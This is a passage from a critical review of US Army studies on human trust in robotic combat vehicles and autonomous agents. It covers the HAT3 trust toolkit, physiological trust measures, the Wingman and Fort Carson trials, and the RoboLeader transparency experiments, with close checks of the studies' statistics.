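| Questionnaires | Ratings of trust, including Schaefer's scale, and of states such as stress and team cohesion | Version 1.0 |
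| REFLECT | Who speaks, how often and on which communication network | Version 1.0 |
| Network Analysis | Who talks to whom, and which people pass information between others | Version 1.0 |
| Bag of Words | How often people use certain kinds of words, such as angry or positive ones | Version 1.0 |
| VocStr | Stress or mental load, estimated from the sound of a voice | Planned |
| Physiological module | Heart rate variability, pupil size and the skin's electrical activity | In development |
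| Behavioral and facial measures | Eye movements, use of the controls and facial expressions | Planned |

Most of these signals are at best indirect evidence of trust. A commander who suddenly does most of the talking may distrust the crew, or may have spotted the enemy. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that the communication, physiological and facial measures are promising but not yet fully validated. Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues (2023) report in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* that automatic transcription has been too inaccurate for easy analysis of what crews say.

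The first version also did not show whether trust was calibrated to the robot's performance. It showed high trust in green and low trust in red, so a crew that dangerously overtrusted a failing robot would appear in green. Neubauer and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that a later version might use red for both too much and too little trust. That would require data on system performance, which they still planned to add.

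### Seven soldiers and 300 variables

*Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to validate such signals. It used data from an ARL simulator experiment on technology aids and crew size. The crew operated a control vehicle, from which they commanded two armed, uncrewed robotic combat vehicles (RCVs). Six soldiers took part in the first week, and a seventh joined as commander in the second. They completed 17 scenarios of about an hour each while wearing sensors for heart activity, breathing, brain activity and eye movements. After each session, they rated their trust in one another and in the automation.

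Crowell and colleagues examined about 300 variables. In the simplest analysis, they compared trust ratings with average heart rate, breathing rate and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress). The table gives the correlations, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

| Signal | Trustworthiness of teammates | Trustworthiness of the system | Trust in automation |
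|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.04 | 0.37* | −0.02 |
| Heart rate variability | 0.22* | −0.30* | −0.23 |
| Breathing rate | −0.21 | 0.31* | 0.53* |

Crowell and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign that people respond differently to trusting humans and trusting machines. Soldiers who trusted their teammates seemed calmer, while those who trusted the automation seemed more aroused. But the last two columns come from two questionnaires about the same technology, and heart rate was related to scores on only one of them. A monitor that estimated trust from heart rate would produce different estimates depending on which questionnaire its designers had chosen.

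The report's summary is also more positive than its results. It lists heart rate among the variables associated with trust in teammates, despite the correlation of 0.04. The table for the other half of the teammate questionnaire repeats the same numbers, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot check whether heart rate was related to that half. The summary also lists friendly, "affiliative" language, although its p-value of 0.069 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

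A larger analysis used almost 7,500 tests to compare 287 physiological variables, 267 of them from brain recordings, with each item on the three questionnaires. At the usual threshold, about 370 tests would look significant by chance even if none of the signals were related to trust. To guard against this, Crowell and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction separately to each questionnaire, dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Fifteen correlations remained significant, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.71. Eleven involved brain signals, and none concerned trust in teammates.

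The correction also doesn't address the fact that all the ratings came from the same seven people. Suppose one soldier rates the automation highly after every session and has pupils that vary a lot in size, while another always rates it poorly and has steadier pupils. Their two dozen data points could form a convincing line even if neither soldier's pupils varied any more or less as their trust changed. Crowell and colleagues describe no adjustment for repeated ratings in this analysis, so the very small p-values probably overstate the evidence.

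They did adjust for it in the speech analysis by looking for changes within each person, and the correlations were much weaker. Soldiers spoke more when they trusted their teammates more (0.20) and used fewer adjectives when they trusted the automation more (−0.22), perhaps because they relied on the shared display to convey details. Contrary to the team's prediction, greater trust in teammates went with more negative language (−0.20). Each correlation accounts for only 4 or 5 percent of the variation. The team compared six features of speech with about five measures of trust and found three significant results, when they could expect one or two by chance.

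Soldiers who operated the same vehicle had more closely matched changes in pupil size than soldiers in different vehicles (average correlations of 0.25 and 0.14). Across 16 missions, however, closer matching was not significantly related to how cohesive the team felt. The relationship became significant when Crowell and colleagues counted all 203 pairs of soldiers separately, but those pairs overlap, because each soldier belongs to as many as six pairs in a mission. The researchers also found no relationship between any trust rating and how quickly crews hit targets.

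Crowell and colleagues noted their small sample and called the work exploratory. They recommended experiments that deliberately change people's trust while holding other influences on the body steady. *Neurophysiological Correlates of Trust in Robots* (Kessler, 2020) had already reported two experiments close to this, in which people watched a robot identify civilians correctly either 95 or 75 percent of the time. Brain responses changed predictably with the robot's reliability, skin conductance gave mixed results, and heart rate variability showed no evident change. None of the measures correlated significantly with changes in trust. A brain signal may therefore show that a person has noticed a robot's mistake without showing whether they trust the robot any less.

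## Do soldiers trust robots too much or too little?

Soldiers in the Army's field trials gave armed robotic vehicles low trust ratings, but the vehicles were new and faulty, so the soldiers may have been right not to trust them. Clearer evidence of overtrust comes from simulations, in which experimenters decide when a machine gives bad advice and can count how often people follow it.

### Cadets and a simulated armed robot

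The Army's Wingman program paired a crewed Humvee with an armed, uncrewed one. One crew member in the first vehicle could steer the robot or let it follow waypoints, and another controlled its gun. The weapon software could find possible targets and keep the gun aimed at them, but a person had to decide whether to fire.

Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, studied this arrangement in a small laboratory at West Point, using the real vehicle's software and a virtual gunnery range. They recruited 48 cadets, but no-shows, technical problems and unfinished sessions left them with data from 12 pairs. One cadet in each pair drove the robot and the other was its gunner. Ralph Brewer, a retired master sergeant and co-author of the study, played the commander.

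After five minutes of instruction and an untimed practice run, each pair completed two exercises of five engagements. Targets stayed up for 100 seconds in the first exercise and 50 seconds, the Army's standard, in the second. Average scores were 61 and 65 out of 100, not a significant difference. Every pair did the exercises in the same order, so practice may have made up for the shorter time. In the opening engagement of each exercise, the average time from spotting a target to hitting it fell from 49 seconds in the first exercise to 28 in the second. Across both exercises, the pairs reached the qualifying score of 70 in 58 of 120 engagements.

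The cadets rated their readiness, confidence and trust from 1 to 7. Most averages were between 5.3 and 5.8, but trust in the weapon's autonomy averaged 4.42 among gunners and 4.63 among drivers, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Schaefer and colleagues described the ratings overall as relatively high.

Pairs that hit targets faster in the second exercise also trusted the weapon's autonomy more (r = −0.627 between hit time and trust). The researchers called this correlation significant but printed a p-value of 0.060, above the usual threshold. With 12 pairs, a correlation of that size should have a p-value of about 0.03, so at least one of the printed figures is probably wrong. The researchers concluded that using the weapon successfully builds trust in it. It is equally possible that cadets who already trusted the aiming software relied on it more and so hit their targets sooner.

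The physiological results are harder to interpret. Schaefer and colleagues had suggested that trust would go with high heart rate variability, a low heart rate and low skin conductance. During the exercises all three rose above their resting levels, which fits neither their description of high trust nor that of low trust. They also inferred that the teams were cohesive because answers to different questionnaire items were correlated. But they calculated these correlations separately for drivers and gunners, so the results show that a cadet who gave one high rating tended to give others, not that partners agreed.

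The Army announced the study in an article headlined *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*, which said that crew members and artificial agents had "demonstrated trust and cohesion". The participants were cadets, though some had served as enlisted soldiers, and nobody measured whether the software trusted them. According to the article, Robert Thomson, another co-author, said the work involved an actual live-fire exercise, but all the shooting was virtual. *Identifying New Team Trust and Team Cohesion Metrics* (Milner, Seong and colleagues, 2020), a conference paper by the cadets and researchers who ran the study, concludes more modestly that performance, behavior and physiological data "may provide useful windows" into trust. The researchers were looking for ways to measure trust, and the cadets' ratings show moderate trust in a simulated weapon after less than an hour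 of use.

### What went wrong on the range

The real vehicles were less dependable. In October 2018, four soldiers and four Marines became the first troops to operate Wingman, at Fort Benning in Georgia. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) includes the troops' comments and a log of faults. Each crew completed four dry runs (without ammunition), one run with blanks and two with live rounds, each scored out of 700. The soldiers scored 677 on their last dry run, but 306 and 563 with live rounds. The Marines scored 579 on their last dry run, and 178 and 327 with live rounds. In their first live runs, both crews failed to fire in three of the seven engagements.

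The log includes misfires, frozen video and lost radio links. On the last day, the soldiers' gun fired at too high an angle, which led to a cease-fire, and the Marines' gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Crew members said that losing contact with the robot damaged their trust and that the unreliable weapon made them feel unsafe. These reactions were sensible given the failures in the log.

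One complaint was about a deliberate feature. If a gunner disarmed the weapon and then squeezed the palm switch, the gun swung upward into a "surveillance mode". The developers had not expected gunners to disarm the weapon between targets, but this was standard practice for these crews, and to them the gun seemed to jump for no reason. An explanation would have corrected that belief, but the sudden movement would still have made aiming harder, and the engineers turned the mode off.

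Both crews also wanted more autonomy on the real vehicle. They asked for software they had used in the simulator, which turned the gun toward a target automatically. It was inactive on the vehicle, and the development team advised against using it because elevation errors made it inaccurate. The crews' good experience in the simulator could therefore have led them to overtrust it on the range. One suggestion for better training included a similar concern, that practicing a single scenario too much can build too much confidence.

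### Twelve soldiers at Fort Carson

In 2020, the Army tested a larger system at Fort Carson in Colorado. Soldiers controlled RCVs from inside modified armored fighting vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied 12 soldiers from one platoon. Four crewed the two control vehicles, and the other eight were operators and gunners in four RCV crews. They trained in simulation and then on the actual vehicles before the live-fire evaluation. The table shows the RCV crews' scores in the evaluation's seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points.

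| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 689 |
| 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |

The crews reached the qualifying score of 70 in 23 of the 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, was slow to identify targets and to fire. Brewer and colleagues give crew 3's total as 684, but its scores add up to 689, which is also consistent with their reported average of 568.3.

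Despite these good scores, the soldiers did not report much trust. They rated their trust in systems that helped them see their surroundings, such as 360-degree cameras, from 0 to 100. RCV operators' ratings averaged 25.9, and the averages for the other positions ranged from 42.9 to 52.3. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations above 30. The RCV crews also rated the robotic vehicle itself from 1 to 7, and every average fell below the neutral score of 4.

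| Quality of the robotic vehicle | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The operators' averages fit seven sets of answers, with totals of 15, 13, 11 and 10 for the four qualities, and the gunners' averages fit six sets. There were only eight soldiers, so some of them probably filled in the questionnaire more than once. If the operators did complete seven sets, the published standard deviations are possible only if at least five of the seven ratings for each quality were 1, the lowest score available. In that case the operators' distrust was nearly unanimous, although one rating for safety must have been a 6.

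Soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues attributed this partly to technical problems and partly to a speed limit on the RCV's autonomous mode. The speed limit gave soldiers a reason to drive manually even if they trusted that mode.

The gunners gave the vehicle's autonomy a low rating even though the operators were the ones who drove. Brewer and colleagues suggested that operators may have influenced their gunners' opinions, so distrust might spread within a crew. If it does, one soldier's bad experience could discourage several others from using a working system. But gunners could also have formed their own view by watching the vehicle stall or hearing the operator struggle with it. Their ratings may not even reflect distrust, since a gunner whose partner drove the robot by hand all day could reasonably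 disagree that it was autonomous without distrusting it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask each soldier for a rating before the crew talked and record what each had seen.

The researchers also transcribed four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6 to 8 percent of the speech in most of the runs and about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring one, compared with about 2.7 percent in ordinary language. The researchers suggested that such words might indicate how well a team is working and perhaps how much trust there is. But four runs is a small sample, and crews who find more targets may simply have more sightings to report.

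### Was the soldiers' distrust a mistake?

Brewer and colleagues wrote that safety concerns, unfamiliar equipment and unexplained failures had left some soldiers with "less than optimal trust". The phrase implies that the soldiers should have trusted the systems more. The paper does not establish this, because it does not report how often the autonomous driving or the cameras failed. The gunnery scores do not show how reliable the machines were either, because they measure the combined performance of soldiers and machines, and the soldiers were doing many of the machines' tasks themselves.

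Without a record of how reliable the machines were, we can't tell whether the operators' average trustworthiness rating of 1.57 was too low or about right. The paper describes the systems as early in development and in need of further testing, so caution seems reasonable. As with the SWORDS robots in Iraq, doubts about a machine with known faults are poor evidence that people underestimate robots in general.

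The comparison with the cadets supports the same conclusion. They rated most aspects of working with the simulated robot above 5, whereas the soldiers rated the real one below 4. The questions and the machines differed, so the ratings can't be compared precisely. But the cadets' robot did not lose its radio link on a real range or fire real bullets, so the Army would probably overestimate soldiers' readiness to trust robots if it relied on simulators alone.

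Low trust that is justified now could become undertrust if the robot improves. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) cites experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early drops in a robot's reliability lowered trust much more than later drops. Soldiers who first meet a robot as a faulty prototype might still distrust it after engineers fix the faults. The Fort Carson trial could not test this, because it did not follow the same soldiers onto an improved vehicle.

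### When people accept bad advice

Neither field trial was designed to detect overtrust. To do that, researchers need situations in which the machine is wrong and the person could notice, and they need to count how often the person does. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) created such situations in the ARL report *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, using RoboLeader, a software agent that helps plan routes. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and communicating with command. According to *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, which describes the same kind of task, RoboLeader recommended six route changes in each scenario, and four were correct.

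A participant who accepted every recommendation would therefore accept two bad routes out of six, a behavioral sign of overtrust, while one who rejected every recommendation would turn down four good routes, a sign of undertrust. Because the experimenters knew which recommendations were wrong, they could tell overtrust from undertrust, which was impossible at Fort Carson.

Wright and colleagues assigned each participant to one of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, RoboLeader gave its recommendation without its reasoning. At the middle level it added the reasoning, and at the highest it also added information that made the situation more ambiguous. The team ran two versions of the experiment. Participants received information only about the convoy's current route in the first version, and about the alternative route as well in the second.

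In the first experiment, seeing the reasoning made participants less complacent. The extra information at the highest level of transparency undid some of this benefit, as complacency increased, performance fell, and trust became less well calibrated.

People who saw none of the agent's reasoning and people who saw the most may have accepted bad routes for different reasons. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) analyzed participants' eye movements along with their responses. They concluded that people who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed and had trouble using what they read. Counting only wrong acceptances would classify both groups as overtrusting, although an overwhelmed operator may not trust the agent very much. An overwhelmed operator needs a simpler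 display, and more encouragement to check the agent's work could make matters worse.

In the second experiment, access to RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on complacency. Participants could now compare the two routes for themselves, so the agent's explanation may have added less. Differences between individuals mattered more, and Wright and colleagues suggested that these may affect performance more than transparency does when people have plenty of information about their task. This is further evidence that a user's own traits matter, contrary to the impression left by the 2011 meta-analysis. It also means designers cannot assume that an explanation that helps one soldier will help another, or will help the same soldier in a different situation.

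### Robots that explain their decisions

Wang and Pynadath of the University of Southern California and Hill of ARL tested explanations that a robot generated automatically. They recruited 160 people online and paid them $10 each to search a simulated town with a robot scout. The search had three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned a building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear before entering. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

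The researchers made six versions of the robot by combining two levels of ability with three kinds of message. The high-ability robot was always right. The low-ability robot had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants heard only the robot's conclusion. Others also heard how confident it was, such as 78 percent, and a third group heard what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

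A robot's confidence figure can help a participant decide whether to wear the gear. Suppose a death adds ten minutes, or 600 seconds, of repeated searching, and wearing the gear adds 60 seconds. The gear is then worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above 60 / 600 = 10 percent. If the robot is 95 percent sure that a building is safe, going in without gear adds an expected 0.05 × 600 = 30 seconds, so the participant should skip the gear. If the robot is only 67 percent sure, the expected delay is 0.33 × 600 = 198 seconds, so the participant should wear the gear. If the robot reported only "safe" both times, the participant couldn't tell the two cases apart.

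Wang and colleagues reported that explanations improved the robot's transparency, people's trust and the team's performance. The performance result is the most informative, because more trust could be harmful if the robot had a faulty camera, while better performance suggests that the explanations also helped people decide. The researchers measured trust partly by compliance, or how far participants followed the robot's recommendations. Full compliance with an imperfect robot would be a sign of overtrust.

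These explanations also depend on how well the robot can judge its own accuracy. The low-ability robot's confidence fell when its other sensors contradicted the faulty camera. If nothing contradicted the camera, or if the robot overestimated how accurate its sensors were, it could report high confidence in a wrong answer. A list of sensor readings offers some protection, because a participant who finds gunmen after the camera detected none can work out which sensor is faulty. The online participants risked only their time, but a soldier in combat might be killed before working this out.

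### The research since 2023

ARL's next step was to build tools that could follow a team throughout a mission. *Assessing Human-Autonomy Teams* (Brewer, 2023) presented two of them, the HAT3 trust toolkit and the Toolkit for Continuous Team Assessment (T-CAT). T-CAT replays and displays mission data so that soldiers can review what they and their machines did, and its models are meant to estimate how effective the team is. A planned addition to HAT3 would measure system performance, which the Fort Carson trial did not measure.

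Other Army laboratories have taken up the same questions. In 2023, the Defense Department established a center for measuring calibrated trust in AI, and the Army's Armaments Center took on the weapons work. At one of its live-fire events, described by Mezzacappa and colleagues, 18 soldiers used a drone that dropped training rounds on targets. The researchers divided them into three groups, and the drone worked with a different level of success for each. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers trained with an armed four-legged robot, which malfunctioned before two of them could finish practicing.

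Comparing the three drone groups could directly test calibration, because soldiers whose drone failed more often should have trusted it less. The soldiers completed trust questionnaires before and after using the drone, but the researchers reported no trust scores for the groups in their 2025 paper and wrote that the analysis was still under way. The Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which is separate from ARL, published *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), on how transparency and handoffs affect workload, situational awareness and trust in aviation.
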